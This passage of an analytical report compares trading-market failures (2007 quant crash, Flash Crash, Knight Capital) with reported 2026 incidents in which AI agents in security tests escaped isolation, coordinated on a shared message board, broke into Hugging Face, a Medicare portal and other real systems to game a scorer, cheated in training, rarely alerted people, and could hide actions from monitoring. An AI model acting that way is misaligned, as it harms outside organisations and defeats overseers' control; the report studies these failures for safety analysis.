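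Khandani and Lo quote Goldman Sachs' chief financial officer as saying that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such day would be almost impossible in the lifetime of the universe. More likely, the risk estimates were wrong because they were based on years when few funds used the strategy, and the danger in 2007 came from the number of funds using it.

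The episode removed many funds, but hundreds or thousands of similar ones were still in business four years later. Farmer and Skouras cite anecdotal evidence that funds which held on through the crisis made enormous profits as soon as the others had gone. The strategy paid well again because fewer people followed it, which is an example of density dependence. Selection probably removed the funds with the most debt, but the survivors' high profits gave newcomers a reason to try the same strategy.

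A rule that stops trading when the market falls would have done little here, because some shares rose while others fell and the damage came from the difference between their movements.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The next failure took minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate American shares and futures, traced it to one large order. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

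High-frequency firms bought many of these contracts at first, then reached the limits of what they wanted to hold and began to sell, largely to each other. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:28, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. The selling program set its pace by trading volume, so this rapid exchange made it sell faster.

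At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. The disruption had already spread to individual shares, where many market makers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or stopped quoting. Some shares in large companies briefly traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those just before the crash.

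Observers have disagreed about who was responsible for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency firms in the futures market traded much the same way during it as on the days before. Farmer and Skouras cite the data firm Nanex, which blamed a sell-off by market-making programs that could not keep up with the volume of data. Farmer and Skouras also read the regulators' report as evidence that a group of market makers left the market at the same moment.

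These accounts can be reconciled. A firm that always keeps its holdings small can make a crash worse without changing its behaviour. In normal trading, it resells what it buys within seconds to somebody willing to hold it, but for several minutes on 6 May nobody was willing.

Most of the repair after the crash came from new rules. From June 2010, American exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price had moved by 10 percent within five minutes. Moving price limits replaced these pauses from 2013. There is little evidence that the crash drove market makers with small positions out of business. In the Swedish data, most of which come from after the crash, firms with relatively small holdings earned more.

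Cancelling trades also weakened selection. It spared sellers whose programs had accepted a cent for a valuable share, and it took the profit from anyone who had been ready to buy. That may have been fair, but it gave firms even less reason to keep money aside for the next crash.

Flash crashes also happen in bond markets. Aquilina and colleagues mention one in American government bonds on 15 October 2014, which a backlog of messages at the exchange may have helped cause. In 2011, Farmer and Skouras had warned that they worried more about bond markets than share markets, because an absurd share price is easy to recognise, but a sudden jump in the interest rate on Spanish debt could look like real news and cause a panic.

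### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American market maker, failed through an error of its own. It had installed new software for handling small investors' orders on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held old code that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new orders activated that code.

According to the SEC's order against the firm, the system received 212 customer orders that morning and sent millions of orders in response. Over 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 different shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

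The usual safeguards gave little protection. Knight's system had sent its staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The episode ended when Knight's staff worked out which of their own programs was responsible and stopped it, not because of trading halts, which respond to large price movements. A rule in force since 2011 required firms to check their orders against set limits before sending them to an exchange. The SEC found Knight's checks inadequate and fined it $12 million, less than a thirtieth of the trading loss.

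Selection against Knight was quick. Other investors had to rescue it within days, and it merged with a rival, GETCO, the next year. Its business survived, and by 2014 the merged company had twice Virtu's trading revenue, according to Baron and colleagues. But the owners of the old Knight had lost most of their money, for reasons every competitor could see.

This was an independent loss of the kind the aviation industry learns from. One company made the error, its cause was clear, and other firms could check their own servers for it the same week. In August 2007, by contrast, a fund that checked its own programs would have found nothing wrong.

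### Price spikes too fast for people

Much smaller crashes are common. Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched American share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for moves that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. They counted a move if the price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction and by more than 0.8 percent in total. They found 18,520 cases, an average of more than ten per trading day.

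The paper attributes these spikes to crowding, where many programs make the same choice at once. This happens because a program that has to act within a fraction of a second can use only a little information, which leaves few possible strategies. Over longer periods, people and slower programs have time to respond in different ways.

Golub, Keane and Poon studied similar events and instead attribute most of them to a type of order allowed under American rules. It lets a trader take all the offers on one exchange without waiting to check for better prices elsewhere. A single large order of this kind can run through a thin order book and move the price by several percent, even without a crowd of similar programs.

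The two explanations call for different remedies. More varied programs would help if crowding is the cause, but would change little if the cause is large orders in thin books. In that case, deeper order books would help. In a letter to the futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that collecting orders into batches would deepen the books, because market makers would no longer lose money to faster rivals and could afford to offer larger quantities. Price records alone cannot settle the dispute, because they do not show who sent each order. Farmer and Skouras complained in 2011 that most countries did not collect such data for individual strategies.

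### What carries over to AI agents

Although trading firms guard their programs closely, the funds of 2007 turned out to be nearly the same. AI agents built on one base model start with much more in common. In the simulated markets described earlier, copies of a language model that all read the same false comments pushed prices the wrong way together. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. It added that such programs might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The committee was describing future risks rather than findings from market records.

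Variety does not always make a system more stable. In 1972, the ecologist Robert May showed mathematically that randomly assembled ecosystems become less stable as they gain more species, and biologists still disagree about how far this applies to real ones. Farmer and Skouras note that in simulations, more varied markets are mostly more stable. In one simulation, crashes came when trend followers made up too much of the population. But Farmer and Skouras found little evidence from real markets, because few researchers have been able to see who was trading.

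Most AI agents' results are harder to judge than those of trading programs. Farmer and Skouras estimate that investors need about 8/S² years to discover a profitable strategy and confirm that it works, where S is its yearly Sharpe ratio. This takes about eight years for a typical successful strategy, which has a ratio of 1, and about a month for a high-frequency market maker they cite, which has a ratio of nearly 10. Few other activities produce such steady evidence. The prices an AI purchasing agent obtains are just as easy to compare, so competition over them could become equally intense, but the agent's ability to cope with a fire at the main supplier would stay hidden.

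Exchanges also have powers that most of the economy lacks. An exchange sees every order, can stop all trading in a share at once, and can cancel trades afterwards. Nobody could do the same for purchasing agents that place orders through thousands of separate company systems, and cancelling orders afterwards would not restore the production a factory lost during a month without parts. Even in trading, a halt works only if someone uses the pause well. The five-second pause on 6 May was enough because other traders had money and thought the price was too low. A pause would achieve less if every agent resumed trading with the same mistaken view.

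The trading programs of 2011 followed fixed rules and could not respond sensibly to events their programmers had not foreseen. Farmer and Skouras expected it to be a long time before programs could do better. Language models can now at least attempt to respond to such events, which may prevent some failures like Knight's. An agent that saw 212 orders produce millions of trades might ask a person whether to continue.

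In less active markets, where it is harder to match buyers with sellers, people used to handle much more of the trading than programs did. Farmer and Skouras point out that once programs have permanently replaced these people, nobody is left to step in when the programs stop. A company that dismisses its purchasing staff because an agent does their work more cheaply loses a reserve in the same way, but its accounts will show the saving and not the loss.

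## Incident reports: AI agents in 2026 and the time left to respond

Knight Capital's staff stopped their faulty program after 45 minutes, but in 2026 AI developers sometimes took weeks or months to find out what their agents had done. That year's incidents provide evidence about two worries: that copies of one model fail together, and that a shock can arrive faster than anyone can correct the systems that caused it.

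### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it meant each agent to work alone without internet access. Hundreds of the agents nevertheless broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI let three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

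The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve secret data. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the data. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a message where other agents could find it. About 1,200 agents eventually used the same place as a message board, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198 unsolved tasks.

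Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret data for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the data. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for records showing how it worked. About 700 agents took part.

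### Was this the pursuit of a single objective?

The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited access to the scorer, or information about it, as a reason for joining, and 89 were trying to get solutions or the records of earlier attempts. An AI model classified the reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

These agents resemble lean maximizers. An agent's equivalent of a reserve is a readiness to stop and report failure when a task seems impossible, which loses points whenever more effort would have succeeded. OpenAI had trained the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents to be highly persistent. Its training had also rewarded cheating. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original obtained the original, copied it and earned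 a reward. Attempts to bypass the limits of the training environment became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model. Training had selected for whatever scored well, including behaviour that OpenAI did not want.

However, an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done everything these agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their runs and whose results would only help others. Recruiters looked for agents with little working budget left, and one volunteer wrote in its reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This fits the finding of Jarne Ornia and colleagues that an agent with little left to lose will gamble while somebody else bears the larger loss. But agents also wrote about helping their "peers" when they expected no benefit, possibly because OpenAI had trained its models to work together on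 other tasks. The agents pursued their narrow objective partly as a group, as Zhang, Brennan and Lo expected of individuals with highly correlated risks.

### How alike the copies were

More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined the attack. This rate of shared failure is higher than most measurements on test questions found, but the two are hard to compare because these agents read each other's messages, whereas models answering test questions don't see each other's answers. One agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

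The 533 agents were also an unusual group. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Most of those that did had impossible tasks, and agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore good evidence that copies can fail together when they face the same obstacle and can communicate, but it doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the shared model and how much to the message board. Both probably helped spread the mistaken belief about the scorer, since the agents drew the same conclusion from the same paper and then repeated it to newcomers.

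A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept using stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. The same model could therefore reach different decisions, though it rarely did. Some agents that stayed out may have been busy with other work rather than refusing.

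Such variation gives little protection when one agent's success lets all the others follow. If 700 agents each had an independent 1 percent chance of starting an attack, the chance of at least one doing so would be 99.9 percent.

The same arithmetic could favour safety, because one agent alerting a person might have ended the attack. If each of 1,200 agents had a 1 percent chance of raising the alarm, they would produce about twelve warnings. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried. Some of them wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Giving agents an easy way to report problems, and training them to use it, may therefore be a hedge that takes little effort.

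Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse them. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and that they could not rule out deception. Kim and colleagues found a similar fault in judge models that accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

### One contractor and four developers

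Another group of incidents involved a supplier that several developers share, the Israeli security company Irregular, which tests their models. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Irregular had not isolated the models as intended, so they could reach the internet, and some broke into real systems. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure.

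On 6 August, *Meta AI Agent Hacked Company During Security Test* (Ticong, 2026) reported that one of Meta's models had hacked another company and that Meta was investigating. Google's case became public in September. According to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had gained access to three real organisations during tests. At least some of these breaches belong with the Irregular cases, because Bloomberg names Anthropic among the affected developers, but its report does not establish that all three happened at Irregular. The attack on Hugging Face is not one of the Irregular cases, since OpenAI described its own incident at Irregular as separate from that attack, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

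TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* distinguishes models that broke through their isolation from models that found a route left open by mistake. Some of the latter had been told they were in a simulation. Such a model may have attacked a real company because it thought the company was part of the exercise, which is a different fault from knowingly attacking a real one.

One contractor's mistake exposed several of these developers, even though they compete with each other and train their own models. Buying agents from two of them therefore did not guarantee that the agents' failures would be independent. Models from four companies all used the opening, but we can't say how likely any of them was to do so without knowing how many test runs stayed within bounds.

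A shared supplier can also speed up repairs, since one fix protects every client. Lahav says Irregular solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". He has published few technical details, so outsiders cannot check whether a single error explains all the cases.

### From act to disclosure

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was gathering information about medical spending on 18 June when a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent then hacked the portal and obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

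OpenAI discovered this only because it reviewed old runs after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, its security team had documented the case by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

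The table lists the delays, with a dash where the accounts used here give no date. The April date for Anthropic comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | Disclosure | Delay from act to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July, to the public | 10 days |
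| Medicare portal | 18 June | by 12 August | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
| Google, at Irregular | May | – | September | 3 to 5 months |
| Meta, at Irregular | – | – | by 6 August | – |
| Anthropic, three breaches | from April | – | 30 July | up to 4 months |

The ten-day figure for Hugging Face is due in large part to the company's own actions. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already done so.

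OpenAI also had earlier chances to act. On 26 May, 46 days before the attack, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged the same kind of behaviour, but the staff on call let the test continue. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It closed the weaknesses it knew about, erased the old messages and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

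There were weeks to prevent the attack, but only hours to limit it once it was under way. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to controlling large parts of its systems.

New models were appearing every two or three months. GPT-5.5 was in use by April and GPT-5.6 Sol by July, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The Hugging Face disclosure came well within the time a model stays current. But the Australian government heard about the Medicare breach a week after Astra's release began, too late for customers to consider it when choosing between the models on sale in June. When disclosure takes this long, the market can do little to remove a dangerous version before its developer replaces it.

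A developer that learns a lesson late can still apply it to its next model, but faults can also pass from one model to the next. The agents that built the July message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while agents were already using an earlier board. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material the attackers had left behind and used it to regain control of the same service. Retiring the first model would not have prevented this, because what its agents had learned was stored outside the model.

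### Correction or recurrence?

There is a case for optimism. TechRadar's article, by a manager at a security company, argues that failures during tests let defenders find weaknesses before criminals exploit them widely. The known damage was limited, and in response OpenAI withdrew the research model and stopped work on models derived from it. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses in its products could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. METR had already documented 44 incidents involving major developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Aviation was able to learn from many small, separate failures, and the same could be true of AI if someone investigates these incidents.

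Most of the breaches disclosed after July had happened earlier, so the number of disclosures is evidence of slow reporting rather than of a failure to learn. Only incidents that began after July can show whether the corrections worked.

In one such incident, the research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents would respond to an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to mathematical problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that on 20 October about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark involved, for passwords and private records. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm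 this.

This is weak evidence about OpenAI's repairs, since the model came from another developer and the instructions encouraged persistence. But it shows that three months after the attack on Hugging Face, a research company could still give agents an impossible task without containing them properly. Epoch AI also set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and tried more than 200 times to reach the private records. Agents will evidently write to people if they can, but a hotline alone does not stop such attempts.

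On 20 September, after OpenAI's repairs, an agent in one of its training runs again got round the internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The failure had recurred within about two months, but this time OpenAI reported it within days.

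People also learn nothing from frequent failures if nobody records them. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that exposed the same company passwords in ten sessions over three weeks. The assistant did not carry what it had learned from one session to the next, and the company did not step in. The account comes from a firm that sells tools for monitoring such agents, but the fault it describes is plausible.

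On balance, the record suggests that developers can correct faults they have noticed, though often later than the next release and sometimes only after an outsider has noticed them first. It is less reassuring about a large shock, because correction alone did not end the July attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

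## Observation: what competition has done to AI developers

After the incidents of summer 2026, developers paused some of their own work. The time an AI company spends on safeguards is a kind of reserve, because it delays new models but helps only when something would otherwise have gone wrong. Whether companies can keep this reserve under competition depends on how much they lose by delaying models.

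### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

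Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all teams choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance where se/µ = 1/n, which gives

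s = µ/(en).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Teams choose less safety when they have more rivals, because a team that will probably lose has little to fear from its own recklessness but gains as much as before from a small advantage. When µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2.

Now suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can draw level only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. Winning is then worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader therefore chooses a safety of Δ/e, the highest level at which the second team gains nothing by competing. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader wins with a safety of 0.3 and has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

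The table gives the probability of disaster at e = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas. When µ is higher, capability matters more and a team gains less by skipping precautions.

| µ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

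Knowledge raises the danger because teams take the largest risks when they know that they are weak or that the race is close. More rivals usually raise it too, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the probability of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Lower enmity always helps. If two teams know nothing about capabilities and µ is 1, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk.

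These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race with one prize, whereas AI companies release one system after another and the losers stay in business. The model also assumes that precautions never improve the product. A reader of *AI arms race*, a forum post about the model, objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world.

### How quickly the lead changes

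AI companies are closest to the case in which everyone knows everyone's capability, because public benchmarks show roughly how good each released model is. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

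However, the count covers models, not companies, so it exaggerates how quickly a company loses the lead. In 2025, the lead passed from OpenAI's o3 to o3-pro, then GPT-5, then GPT-5 Pro. None of these models led for more than 61 days, but by Epoch AI's scores OpenAI led for about seven months, from April until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Epoch AI also counts any increase as a change of lead, however small. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

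Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a pause that delays a developer's next model by two weeks sets the developer back by about half a point. That is more than the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5, and it could decide which company ranks first, although few customers would notice the difference when using the models.

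A leading American company that stops development for two weeks risks its rank among the leaders more than its lead over the rest of the field, which is months long. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, and that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023.

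### Anthropic's conditional promise

From 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced that pledge with promises that depend on its competitors.

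Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay its work until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic has not promised to wait if a competitor without strong safeguards is close behind.

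The policy resembles the leader's choice in the race model, where safety equals Δ/e and so grows with the lead. Leads on Epoch AI's index have mostly lasted weeks, which suggests Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that no competitor was about to catch up.

Anthropic argues that a developer that paused alone would let the least careful developers set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". The new policy is therefore evidence that Anthropic expected a pause to put it at a competitive disadvantage, not that a pause had already done so. Alchian's firms disappear when they make losses, but a company that expects a loss can drop a precaution years before keeping it would lose it any customers.

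People who followed the policy closely disagree about how much changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who pushed for the new version, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A critic replying to it on the forum LessWrong says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments but gives it credit for admitting this.

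The old promise was weaker than many people believed, so Anthropic's obligations changed less than the headlines suggested. The reasoning behind the change still matters, because rivals cannot rely on a promise that a company may withdraw when it becomes burdensome, so it gives them little reason to slow down themselves.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises do not cover. Anthropic would therefore make that decision at the time, when the pressure to continue would be strongest.

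### Pauses and a shelved release

Developers did stop some work in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. After those two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began to rewrite its main safety document. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

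On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training again after another agent reached the internet. This time it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments during the pause. They found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

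OpenAI itself decided to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

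OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, because in tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI probably lost more by this than it would have by pausing research, since it had already built the product. But customers also do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the decision partly supports the objection to the race model that some precautions make a better product.

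Anthropic also held back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its policy allowed it to do this whether or not it was ahead of its competitors.

These cases show that competition does not prevent a short pause once a danger has become public. They are weaker evidence that a company will hold back before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI let its agents continue after several warnings and stopped them only when the damage was known. By then, a pause need not be a sacrifice, because it can also protect the company's reputation.

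Holding back was also less risky in August, because when two leading companies slow down during the same weeks, neither loses much ground to the other. In September, by contrast, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's pause began. On 7 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had shared first place in the Artificial Analysis ranking with 53 points. By 29 September, Opus 5.5 led with 58. The pause cannot explain this gain, because Anthropic must have trained the model before OpenAI stopped. Any ground OpenAI lost in those 11 days would show up in later models.

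### Calls for a common pace

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

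Armstrong and colleagues likewise suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would choose separately. But each team would still gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. Without waiting for other developers, Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators but not to slowing down. One would expect this if inspection sets a company back less than delay does.

A common slowdown would also keep the leading companies ahead of those trying to catch up, so a rival might suspect the leaders' motives even if their concern about safety is sincere.

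### Revenue after the pauses

Reported sales grew quickly during these months. In mid-August, The Business Times put OpenAI's revenue at a current rate of more than $40 billion a year. On 29 September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. The two figures may not use the same method, so the apparent rise of 75 percent in under seven weeks is uncertain. Reuters reported in August, citing a single unnamed source, that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. All three figures are recent sales converted into a yearly rate.

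Even if the figures are right, they don't show that pausing has no effect on revenue. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued during the August pause. Customers in September were paying for models that OpenAI had already trained. A delay in training reduces revenue only when the next model arrives late. That could be months afterwards, and the effect of the pause might then be hard to distinguish from that of an ordinary technical delay.

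Growth also hides losses to competitors. Suppose a company has $40 billion of a $100 billion market. If its sales rise to $70 billion while the market doubles, its accounts show a very good year, but its share has fallen from 40 to 35 percent.

A better test would compare companies that paused with similar ones that did not, over the following year. This is difficult for 2026 because both OpenAI and Anthropic held something back, and OpenAI released a major new model between its two pauses. So far, the evidence rules out an immediate collapse in sales after a short pause, but not a slower loss of customers or a severe penalty for a pause of several months.

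### What customers can reward

Careful developers could also gain if businesses paid more for reliable agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This suggests many buyers expand their use before they can measure the results, so spending alone is weak evidence of what they value.

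Buyers can at least recognise ordinary reliability. Suppose one agent fails in 2 percent of tasks and another in 1 percent. The gap equals two standard errors after about 1,200 tasks with each agent, which a business giving each 1,000 tasks a month would reach in little more than a month. If each failure costs the business $100, the more reliable agent is worth an extra dollar per task, and its developer can charge for that.

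Now suppose failures are rare but disastrous, with one agent failing in 2 of every 10,000 tasks and the other in 1 of every 10,000. The same comparison takes about 120,000 tasks with each agent, or ten years for this business. If each disaster costs $10,000, the safer agent is again worth an extra dollar per task. But the developer would have replaced both agents many times before a customer of this size could confirm that from its own records.

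## Institutions: liability and insurance

Liability law and insurance can put a price on rare disasters long before customers could learn about them from experience. If a firm is liable for the harm its systems do to others and pays an insurer each year to cover that risk, a reserve that helps once in a century can lower the firm's costs this year.

### A firm with too little to lose

Suppose a lean system saves a firm $3 million a year compared with a hedged one, but has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $1 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $10 million a year, far more than the saving. But a firm with $100 million in assets can pay at most $100 million in damages, so its expected liability is only $1 million a year. It therefore chooses the lean system, which leaves it an expected $2 million a year better off.

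If the law requires the firm to insure against the full $1 billion, an insurer has to charge at least $10 million a year to stay in business, and the lean system no longer pays.

Without compulsory insurance, the choice depends on the firm's wealth. A firm with more than $300 million in assets would choose the hedged system because it has more to lose. Poorer rivals have lower costs and can undercut it, and each could easily operate for decades without a disaster. A rich firm might copy them by running the system through a subsidiary with few assets. Higher damages would not help, because a firm that can't pay $1 billion can't pay $2 billion either. The AI assistant with a limited budget had the same reason to gamble.

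A small amount of insurance changes little. If the law required $50 million of cover, the premium would be at least $500,000, and the firm would still expect to pay only $1.5 million a year in total. The hedged system becomes cheaper only once the firm's cover and assets together exceed $300 million.

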